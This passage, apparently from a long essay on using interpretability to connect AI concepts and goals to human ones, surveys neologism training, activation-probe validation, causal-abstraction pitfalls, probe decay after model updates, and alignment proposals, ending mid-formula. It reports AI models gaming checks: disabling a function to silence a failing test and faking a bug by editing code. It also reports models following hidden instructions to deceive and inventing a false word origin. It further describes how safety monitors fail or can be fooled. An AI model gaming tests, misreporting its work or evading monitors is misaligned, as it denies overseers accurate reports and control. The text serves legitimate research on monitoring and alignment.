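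The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which is about right. A larger study could teach half the players one concept and the other half a different one, then test everyone on both. If the players improved only on the concept they had studied, a general taste for strange moves couldn't explain the improvement.

### Training a new word

The grandmasters learned from examples without needing names. But doctors who want to discuss florn, or ask an AI to look for it, need a word that they and the AI can both use. They can't assume the AI will work out what a new word means. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study in which replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation quality on average.

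Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add the word to the model directly. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it can read. The researchers added one embedding e for the new word and kept everything else in the model fixed. They then trained e on requests such as "Give me a florn answer", each followed by an answer that showed the concept. The simplest version of the training minimises

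−log p(answer | request, e)

They got better results by also using the model's ordinary answers as examples of what to avoid.

They tested seven simple concepts on Google's Gemma 3 4B, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, and measured how much of the gap between ordinary answers and training examples the word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

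On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap. Because the rest of the model hadn't changed, the researchers could ask it what a new word meant. They asked Gemma 12 questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the answers as an instruction. They checked these definitions with "plug-in evaluation", which replaces the new word with its definition and measures whether the answers change in the same way. The definitions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

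These figures partly support an objection that Hewitt and colleagues considered in their earlier essay, that existing words can describe anything a model has learned. For four of the seven concepts, the definition worked at least as well as the new word. Their reply is that a long definition is inconvenient to repeat and hard to combine with other words, just as it would be hard to talk about courthouses without the word "house". In any case, all seven concepts came from short English instructions, so it isn't surprising that English could describe them.

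A harder concept was "likely", meaning that Gemini would assign an answer a higher probability than a reference answer. People can measure this with Gemini but may not recognise it by reading, so they have to rely on its measurable effects. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with a trained word and 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. The trained words also did better when the researchers asked for answers that were short, full of numbers and likely at once.

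### Definitions that puzzle people

Some of Gemma's definitions worked for reasons that aren't obvious to people. After the researchers trained a word for one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65% of the way to the average length of the training examples. It also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

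Gemma explained the synonym by falsely saying that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". So a model can give a synonym that works but make up where it came from. The synonym also had an effect on Gemini, so it isn't peculiar to Gemma, but Google makes both models, and they may have learned from similar data.

Other puzzling synonyms may come from how the researchers set up the training. Each new word's embedding started as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding. The new word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap. The new word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". These synonyms seem to describe the starting word at least as much as the concept. Training the same concept from several starting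 words would show which synonyms depend on the starting word.

A definition can also pass plug-in evaluation and still be wrong. The training examples for wrong answers contained mistakes such as false facts, but the definition was an instruction to give random words, misspellings and strings of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, because a random string is certainly not a correct answer. But someone who relied on this definition would expect nonsense and might trust a fluent answer that was false.

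### Checking that both sides mean the same thing

To catch a mistake like this, builders need cases where different definitions give different answers, such as a fluent falsehood, which is wrong but not nonsense. For florn, they could look for patients who agreed quickly after a long silence but whom the AI doesn't count as florn, and ask how they differ from the patients it does.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, train new words with several kinds of question, which builders could also use as checks. A doctor and the AI would answer separately:

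| Question | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| What is distinctive about how this patient agreed? | One of them doesn't notice florn unprompted |
| Is this patient florn? | They draw the boundary in different places |
| Which of these two patients is more florn? | They judge its degree differently |
| Which of these changes would make her stop being florn? | They rely on different features |

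The first question requires a model that can write the new word. Hewitt and colleagues' method only lets a model read it, so Africa and Holmes also train the numbers the model uses to produce it. If the builders train the word on these questions, they have to test it on different patients and with different wording. In Hewitt and colleagues' tests, words trained in a single sentence form closed 101% of the gap in that form, but 75% across other ways of asking for the same concept. Training on 16 forms, including negations such as "not florn", and for about ten times as many steps, raised the 75% to 96%.

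When a concept is rare, simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose the doctor and the AI each call 10 of 100 patients florn, and six patients are on both lists. They agree about 92 patients, but two people who each picked ten at random would agree about 82 on average. The doctor and the AI therefore reach (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 56%, of the possible agreement beyond chance. That might be enough to decide whom to visit first, but not whose consent is valid.

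If the doctor can't learn florn at all, these questions won't help, and the builders have to test florn's consequences instead. They should write down a prediction in advance, such as "florn patients will withdraw three times as often as others," and compare it with what happens. The AI's own explanation shouldn't count as evidence. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that an AI could easily mislead people about concepts they can't follow.

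### Why ethics is harder than chess

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easy to tell whether a chess concept is useful. AlphaZero's moves win games, so a grandmaster who learns to find them has learned something about winning, even if nobody can define the concept. Centuries of recorded games also show fairly clearly what people already know. The researchers expect it to be harder to establish that knowledge is new and useful in science and medicine.

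Even in chess, success depends on what the player wants. AlphaZero looks for the best move against perfect play, while a grandmaster may prefer one that a tired opponent will find difficult, so a move that counted as wrong in the study could be a good choice in a tournament.

Florn is harder to check than a chess move, because withdrawals take days to appear and can have other causes, but the hospital can still count them. Now suppose the AI groups together some ways of treating patients that its activations represent as wrong, and people see no connection between them. After studying 50 examples, doctors agree with the AI's judgements on new cases 47% of the time instead of 25%. They may have noticed a real wrong they used to overlook, or just learned to judge as the AI does. Both would produce the same scores, and there is no separate outcome to check, such as a chess win or a count of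 withdrawals.

The builders can separate the factual claims from the moral one. They can use interviews to check whether the treatment leaves patients confused or afraid to ask questions, and doctors can then judge those facts in terms they already understand. The doctors should also hear the strongest argument against the AI's grouping, and judge some of the cases without knowing what the AI said. If they still think the cases belong together, they have their own reason to adopt the concept. If they don't, the hospital can treat the AI's grouping as a reason to look more closely at a patient's care, but shouldn't use it to decide whether someone has wronged the patient.

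## Testing whether the interface is reliable

Suppose the builders' probe for coercion does well on the reference cases they held back. Before a hospital relies on it, they should also run these tests, roughly in this order:

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The reader can't simply memorise arbitrary labels | Whether it learned coercion or something that goes with it |
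| An untrained copy of the AI | Training made the information easier to read | Whether that information is the concept itself |
| A reader that sees only the text | The activations add something to the words | What they add |
| Changing the representation | The AI's behaviour changes as predicted | Whether the AI normally works this way |
| New domains | The reader works in those domains too | Every domain nobody tried |
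| Planted answers | The method can find concepts like the planted ones | Concepts that arose in ordinary training |
| A second method | The result doesn't depend on one method's quirks | Errors that both methods share |
| Repetition after retraining | The reader still works on this version | The next version |

### Controls

A flexible reader can score well by memorising. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with random labels. The builders could assign each diagnosis a random colour, such as red for asthma and blue for a broken wrist, and train the same kind of reader to predict the colour. If this reader also predicts the right colours for new patients, it can memorise an arbitrary list. A score of 92% for coercion then means much less, because the reader may only have memorised which employers or wards go with coercion.

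Even an untrained network passes on much of its input in scrambled form, so the builders should also train the reader on a copy of the AI with random weights for comparison, as in the Othello-GPT study.

For a hospital, the most useful control is probably a classifier that uses only the words of the record. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used this kind of control to check probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program) and how to kill a person. On types of prompt they hadn't been trained on, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so the activations contained information beyond the prompts' vocabulary.

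On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the advantage was only 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. A coercion probe with the same fault would flag a patient who jokes that her boss will kill her if she misses the office party.

### Changing the representation

None of these controls shows whether the AI uses the information. Suppose the builders think that the AI works out whether somebody has threatened the patient, and treats her consent as invalid if so. They can test this by swapping part of one patient's activation for another's:

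1. Run the record of a patient who agreed freely and the record of a threatened patient through the AI.
2. In the first patient's activation, replace the part that supposedly represents threats with the same part of the second patient's activation.
3. Let the AI finish its computation, and check whether it now treats the first patient's consent as invalid.

The share of swaps in which the AI answers as the hypothesis predicts is called interchange intervention accuracy.

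The builders also have to measure side effects. The swap should leave the AI's answers about the patient's diagnosis, age and understanding unchanged, and swapping a random part of the same size should have little effect. *Legible Failures* (2026) measures side effects for a different problem, in which language models mix up which obligation belongs to whom. When a probe disagreed with a model's answer, the researchers shifted the activation towards the probe's answer. The shift raised accuracy on all eight models, and the paper reports separately how many wrong answers it corrected and how many right answers it preserved.

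The separate figures matter because overall accuracy can hide harm. Suppose an AI judges 800 of 1,000 patient records correctly. If an intervention corrects half of the 200 mistakes but spoils a tenth of the correct judgements, accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but 80 patients who previously had a correct result now get a wrong one.

### Why a successful swap isn't conclusive

A concept rarely occupies a tidy set of neurons. Researchers therefore learn an invertible map φ that turns the activation h into a new list of numbers, swap some of those numbers, and map the result back:

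h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_first), φ(h_second)))

Researchers train φ so that the swaps have the effects the hypothesis predicts. They usually restrict φ to rotations of the space, but causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, doesn't require this.

If φ can be arbitrarily complicated, the test is empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some φ will match a network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

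- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gets the task right.

The second assumption means an activation identifies its input exactly, so φ can work like an enormous lookup table. For any two records, it can look up the answer the hypothesis predicts and turn the swapped numbers into an activation that produces that answer. The swap succeeds even if the network never computed anything like the variable in the hypothesis.

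Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. In one task, a sentence names Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something away, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first. With a flexible φ, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights. One model learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but its match was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once that model was fully trained.

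The choice of map also affects where in a network a variable seems to be. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps matched much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that it will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that weren't in the training sentences, accuracy was low. Builders should therefore fit φ on some patients, employers and kinds of threat, test it on others, and repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the AI.

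Another defence is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, as it reports no known example of a pretrained language model with a non-linear representation of a causal variable. But small networks sometimes have such representations, so a linear test can miss a concept that the AI uses.

Linear maps can also find a connection that isn't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra number that encodes whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on later computation. A second number determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose the first number is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the model writes "is" when the second number is negative. If "the man" has the activation (−3, −1) and "the woman" has (3, −1), the model continues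 both with "is".

A researcher now swaps the two activations' scores, meaning how far each lies along the direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the axes for these two numbers. The man's score rises from −2.8 to the woman's 1.4, which moves his activation to (0, 2), and the model writes "are". The model doesn't connect the subject's gender to the verb, although the swap makes it look that way. The two scores differed because of the first number, but swapping them also changed the second, which changed the verb.

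The researchers call this a parasite feature. They found examples in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the invented model, the mistake would be visible in the ordinary outputs, since the model writes "is" after both sentences. It would stay hidden if every test sentence about a woman also had a plural subject. The builders therefore need test cases where a threat is the only reason a patient's consent is invalid, and cases where consent is invalid but nobody has threatened the patient.

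### Several explanations of one network

Several incompatible explanations can also pass the same causal test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logic tasks, keeping them small enough to try every explanation of certain kinds. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

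They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answer on their own. They found 85 perfect ones, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute. Then they started from possible algorithms. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. They tried two algorithms, and both passed the swap test perfectly. Between them, the algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

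The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network in the size comparison had just one. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

A hospital's AI could easily record a threat to a patient in two places, A and B, and reject her consent if either is on. A alone would reproduce the AI's answers, and so would B alone, so a search for the smallest circuit couldn't choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses this kind of case and shows that intervening on one place at a time distinguishes the explanations. If the builders switch on A for a patient whom nobody has threatened, the AI rejects her consent, and the same happens with B. Only an explanation that includes both places predicts both results.

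These examples are tiny, but the problem doesn't seem to disappear in language models:

- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour.
- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that computed the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found alternatives in pretrained models of three families, more often when a model was unsure of its answer.
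- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

The last result is the most troubling, because the choice of analysis can change both the location and the function of the circuit found. *Certified Circuits* (2026) adds that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Builders should therefore repeat the search with other reference cases and other reasonable settings, and report every explanation that still holds up.

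Whether it matters which explanation is right depends on how the explanation will be used. Méloux and colleagues discuss the argument that an explanation only has to let people predict and control what the network does. Other researchers had already used this argument to defend swaps that rely on pathways the network doesn't normally use. The argument is good for a builder who wants to steer the AI in situations like those tested, but weaker for a monitor that has to keep working. If the monitor reads only A and later training removes A, the AI will still reject the consent of threatened patients through B, but the monitor will stop detecting threats.

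### New domains, and how many cases to test

Builders should choose new domains by considering how the hospital's cases will differ from their own. Records may come from another country, run to hundreds of pages or include weeks of messages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models perform poorly on long inputs and many-turn conversations.

Other shifts do less damage. In the study of mixed-up obligations, the researchers compared two ways to detect mistakes, a fixed probe and the model's own confidence. The probe kept its advantage in all six models, by an average of 0.10, when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting information. When they combined two changes, the probe kept its advantage in five of the six models, which suggests that tests should include combinations of changes as well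 as single ones.

Suppose the builders test the coercion probe on 300 patients from a new hospital, all of whom somebody has threatened, and it detects every one. If the probe missed a share p of such patients, it would pass all 300 tests with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the probe has no misses in 300 tests, the builders can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 1% of such patients. With no misses, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A single miss in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

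The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the builders drew them at random from the cases they care about. If the 300 records are variations on ten stories, they may be worth little more than ten tests, for which the bound is 26%. The bound also covers only the kind of case tested, so 300 records of patients threatened by employers provide no bound for patients threatened by relatives. The bound also doesn't apply if the AI or someone using it searches for cases that the probe will miss, because those cases are not a random sample.

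### Planting an answer

Builders usually can't look up the right answer inside an AI, but they can train in an answer they already know. For example, they could train a copy of the hospital's AI to give less weight to the wishes of patients who work for one particular company, then ask colleagues who haven't been told to find out what is unusual about the copy. They should also include some unaltered copies, because people who expect to find something unusual may report it even when nothing was changed.

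In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers trained models to hide one of five concepts. Activation oracles, the models that answer questions about activations, could have blind spots for particular concepts. Linear probes could often still identify the hidden concept, even with prompts or a version of the training different from those used to train the probes. The probes' success shows that the concept was still in the activations, so the fault was in the oracles. Without the probes, the builders might have concluded from an oracle's failure that the model lacked the concept.

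A concept planted in a short round of extra training may be unusually easy to find, so failing to find it counts against a method more than finding it counts in the method's favor.

### Rare cases and second methods

Suppose a reader catches 95% of coerced patients and raises a false alarm for 2% of the others. If one patient in 1,000 is coerced, 100,000 records contain 100 coerced patients and 99,900 others. The reader catches 95 of the 100 and also flags 1,998 patients whom nobody has coerced. The share of its alarms that are correct is

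95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

Staff would have to check about 22 alarms to find one coerced patient. That may be acceptable if each alarm leads only to a short conversation, but it would be unacceptable if every alarm cancelled an operation. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To establish that rate, the builders would need to test about 3,000 uncoerced patients with no false alarms.

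A second method can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, makes its mistakes independently, and checks only the 2,093 alarms. It would confirm the alarms for about 90 of the 95 coerced patients and about 40 of the 1,998 others, so 69% of the confirmed alarms would be correct.

In practice, two methods are rarely independent. If both learned from the same staff's labels, or both respond to the word "pressure", the second may confirm nearly all of the first one's false alarms. The builders can measure this by checking how often the second method repeats the first one's mistakes on their reference cases. A probe is best paired with a method that has different weaknesses, such as an interview with the patient by someone who hasn't seen the AI's output.

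### Testing again after the AI changes

Developers keep changing their AI systems, and a reader fitted to one version may fail on the next without any visible sign. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and left the probes unchanged.

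Updates that only stored the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of tests. Updates that trained the model further on new examples lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the type of training. In almost 14%, it ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Averaged over all updates, the probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

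A small fall in AUROC can hide a bigger problem for rare concepts. For harmful requests, the median fall was only 0.024, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the share of harmful requests that the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Tsatsos's results are more encouraging. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC never fell by more than about 0.015. A probe can still work after such a rotation if safe and unsafe prompts remain far apart along its original direction.

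These studies' results may differ because they chose their probes differently. Tsatsos picked the layer where a simple detector worked best and averaged over the last eight tokens, while Duan used six fixed layers and only the last token. Their training data and updates also differed, and nobody has tested which difference matters. For now, builders should assume that any further training might break a probe. They also shouldn't treat a lower probe score as evidence of better behaviour, since *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists.

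The information usually remains in the model even when the old probe fails. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of what the old ones had lost. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same texts through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, the old probe then regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. The probe for personal information returned to its original AUROC of about 0.86.

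This repair could hide a change in what the AI represents, and those scores can't rule this out. The map learns to predict what the old model's activations would have been. If the new model no longer represents an employer's threat as a threat, the map might reconstruct the old representation from other details of the record. The probe's output would then reflect what the previous AI represented. Builders should repeat both the causal tests and the accuracy tests after such a repair.

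A quick comparison can show that something in a model has changed. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) damaged a small Llama model by training it to treat many different words as meaning "to go to an aquarium". They compared how a set of words clustered in the model before and after the training, and could detect even mild damage. But this method compares the shape of the clusters and ignores rotations, and a rotation alone can break a fixed probe. Finding no change therefore doesn't show that the probe still works.

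If a developer replaces the AI with one trained from scratch, the old interface may not work even if the new AI behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small networks that all did a task perfectly. The smallest set of components that carried the task's key variable had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. One way to transfer a reader between models is to describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, which makes different models comparable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this with both the model and the data changed. In one set of tests, the transferred probes scored 77.9 on average, compared with 78.3 for ordinary probes that stayed on the same model. However, results for detecting unsafe content varied between datasets.

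### Research still needed

Researchers need shared benchmarks in which a model's internals are known. They can test every possible explanation only in tiny networks. In larger ones, they can plant a concept with a short round of training. A better benchmark would include models that learned the planted concepts from the start of training, unaltered models for comparison, and value-laden concepts alongside similar concepts that are easily mistaken for them. Its organisers would keep the answers secret so that nobody could tune a method to them.

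The interface also needs tests across model generations. Duan's study covers two models, and Tsatsos's covers four families in which each successor shares its base model's architecture. Neither shows what happens when a developer changes the architecture, training data and size together. Researchers could fix a set of readers and reference cases now, run them on every major release, and publish the failures. For closed models, developers would have to run the tests or give outsiders access to the activations.

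The hardest problem is bounding a reader's errors where people can't check its answers. The bound from 300 tests requires 300 cases with known answers. *Certified Circuits* is about guaranteeing that a circuit won't change much when the examples do, but a stable result can still be wrong.

Researchers could start with a knowledge gap they can measure. They could train a reader on labels from nurses who see only part of each record, then test it on cases that the nurses got wrong and doctors with the full record got right. If the reader agreed with the doctors, it would be more accurate on those cases than the nurses who trained it. The test would give an error rate for the gap between those nurses and those doctors. Applying that rate to the gap between doctors and an AI that knows more than they do would require an argument, from outside the experiment, that the two gaps are alike.

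## Connecting an AI's goals to human concepts

Even if a reader passes every test, the builders still have to make the AI's choices depend on the concept that the reader detects. The reader can detect that somebody coerced a patient, and the AI may schedule her operation anyway. The diamond maximiser used real carbon in its predictions, but its goal did not depend on it. A hospital's AI could likewise use the concept of coercion just to make predictions, for instance about which patients will cancel.

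Researchers have proposed three main ways to connect an AI's goals to a human concept. Builders could point the AI's existing planning at the concept, train the AI so that the concept is active whenever it acts, or build a readable world model first and add goals afterwards.

### Redirecting the AI's own planning

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes a method called "Just Retarget the Search". Builders would find the AI's internal concept for something worth pursuing, such as what its user intends, then find the AI's search process and rewire it so that the concept becomes its goal. This assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI has such a concept. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search inside the AI, meaning a process that accepts any goal and looks for plans to achieve it.

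If the AI were an ordinary program, the last step would change one line:

plan = search(world model, goal)

The AI's goal might be "the ward runs on schedule". Builders would replace it with a pointer to "what the doctor in charge intends" and leave its world model and planning skills unchanged.

Retargeting lets people set an AI's goal directly, so they no longer have to worry that training for one goal has produced a system that pursues another (the inner alignment problem). They still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" is easier to express in an AI's internal concepts than "human values". He expects builders would have to combine several internal concepts to specify the target, and repeat the retargeting as training changes the AI. He also doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

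It is easy to give an AI the wrong goal. For example, an AI that aims at "patients give valid consent" has a reason to collect as many consents as possible, perhaps by recommending unnecessary operations to people who agree readily. The hospital wants consent as a limit on plans that serve other goals. A search that builders can redirect must therefore let them specify limits as well as a goal.

The concept may also be too vague to use. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that an AI's concepts could correspond to what people care about and still be very fuzzy. For example, an AI that has only had to predict cancellations may never have needed to distinguish sharply between pressure and advice.

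### Is there a search to redirect?

Most of the criticism concerns the second assumption. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one participant points out that a system limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so the outcome depends mainly on which plans it generated. If those plans come from learned habits that served the old goal, the system can only use the new goal to pick the least bad of them.

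Wentworth replies that a search can produce its own shortcuts. In a maze, a program can estimate the distance to the exit by ignoring the walls, and that straight-line distance is useful for any start and exit. Such shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal, so they still work when the goal changes. A search may also call itself on smaller problems, in which case builders would replace only the outermost goal and let the AI keep choosing its own subgoals.

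Another participant responds with the example of the chess program Stockfish. Much of its speed comes from rules for judging who is winning and from tables of solved endgames. If its goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible, the tables would be useless and it would have to learn new rules. Wentworth's example is a colleague who, within a couple of years, had to build a prototype of an office, deal with neighbours' complaints about a party and find housing for 13 people at two days' notice. People can take on new goals, though Wentworth grants that they mostly act from habit.

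Both sides could be right about different skills. A hospital AI whose goal is changed from speed to meeting patients' wishes might still plan staff rotas well but be poor at finding out what a frightened patient wants, because its old goal never required it to.

The closest experiments studied networks trained for narrow tasks. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese, and they could partly control where the network went by changing those channels. The network also pursued several goals, depending on the context. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a strong chess network looks ahead. It represents moves it is likely to play later and uses them to choose its current move. Neither study found one general search with a single replaceable goal.

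Partial understanding also helps little with retargeting, because knowing roughly where a search process is doesn't let anyone rewire it. The participant who doubted the second assumption prefers methods such as debate between two AIs, where even a crude tool could help one debater show that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens.

### Training what the model would say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes Anthropic's July 2026 method, counterfactual reflection training, which doesn't require finding a search process. If a model reasons silently with representations of words it could say (the J-space), changing what it would say in a situation should change how it reasons there, even when nobody asks it to say anything.

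Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They took ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let the model start on each, and stopped it at a random turn. In some cases it had already done something undesirable, such as disabling a function to silence a failing test.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection of two to four paragraphs about the situation.
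4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the situation and the question alone.

The model was trained only on the reflections, not on better conduct in the tasks, and it was not asked to reflect in the later tests.

One test had 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one by editing the code. The model had to write a short progress report. The other had 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, for example by overstating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers then suppressed the J-space directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, 176 words in one test and 63 in the other:

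| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, words suppressed | Trained, words suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the faked bugs, suppressing the words cut the trained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03, while the original model's score didn't change. This is good evidence that the advantage came from the new concepts.

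The role-play results are less clear. Suppressing the words raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, reversing about half the improvement, but it also made the original model more deceptive. The trained model's advantage over the original fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so roughly three quarters of the benefit must come from something other than those words. Suppressing "honestly" may also make it harder for a model to write an admission, whatever it was reasoning about. Nanda raised the same concern about suppressing "fake" in the blackmail experiment.

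Both tests measure honesty, and the faked bugs resemble some of the training situations. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how broadly the method generalises, or whether it can instil anything more specific than a tendency to consider ethical principles. They also warn that well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space.

A hospital could train its AI to answer "Has anyone put pressure on this patient?" at random points in its work, and then check whether it treats coerced patients differently when nobody asks. This training would make the AI's concept of pressure more active without correcting it. If the concept leaves out families, the AI may write a thoughtful reflection about employers and overlook a daughter who has threatened to stop visiting. Builders would still need their near misses to discover that omission.

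### Building a readable world model first

The remaining approach is to build a world model that people can read and only then decide what to do with it. This avoids having to search a finished AI for human concepts.

Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that people could align an AI if they could read and edit its world model, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) goes further and proposes a process that produces a readable world model with no agent attached. People could use this model to look for new medicines or better solutions to alignment.

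The idea is to compress a large and varied set of data as far as possible. A good compressor avoids storing the same fact twice, so it should, for example, record the features many trees share in one place and refer back to them. Ruthenis expects this to produce a hierarchy of natural abstractions. To keep the result readable, the process would measure the length of its descriptions in a language people already understand, such as Python. It might still find that some unfamiliar language describes the world better, but the definition of that language in Python would count toward the total length. The shortest definition should be a chain of simple steps that people can follow one at a time, because a huge table of unexplained numbers would be long.

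This addresses the problem of the diamond maximiser, which had to model the world as classical atoms and ended up modelling a computer, made of those atoms, that simulated a different physics. The penalty on definitions should discourage such tricks, but only if the world really has short, layered descriptions, which the agenda assumes.

Ruthenis's evidence is that people can read their own world models. They can explain an economy in terms of firms and a body in terms of organs. But nobody can explain how they recognise a friend's face, and Ruthenis concedes that parts of human knowledge may be accessible only through intuition. He would accept a world model as readable as a person's own.

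The work is at an early stage. He divides it into three parts, which are learning an abstraction from suitable data, recognising a familiar abstraction in a new form, and sorting raw data into suitable sets. He considers the theory of the first part well developed, but he has not yet formalised the second and has only preliminary ideas about the third. His optimistic estimate is that all three will take three to five years.

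Some readers doubt that a good world model can exist without an agent. One notes that there is no end to what one could learn about wrinkled shirts, so something has to care about some questions more than others. Ruthenis answers that people can set these priorities by choosing the data. Another reader warns that people shape most of the world, so an accurate model would have to simulate agents, some of which might try to influence whoever runs it. He would leave agents out of the data where possible and model only biology or physics. That might be enough for drug research, but a model that is supposed to represent consent has to include people.

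### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero is developing a related design called Scientist AI. LawZero's *Research* page describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and with this design LawZero aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Its central component is a predictor that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true.

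Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the theory in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Before training, a program rewrites most sources as reports. If a nurse's note reads "the patient agreed freely", the data contain "the nurse wrote that the patient agreed freely". Whether the patient did agree freely becomes a latent variable, which the predictor estimates from all the relevant evidence, including messages from her employer. Training must also never reward a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. A predictor trained this way should have no incentive to steer events.

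Separate code takes any actions. It also asks the predictor how likely an answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm exceed those of staying silent by more than a limit α. Suppose the risk is 1% with silence and 5% with the answer. The difference is

ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 1.65

so a system with α = 1 would stay silent.

The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

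P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

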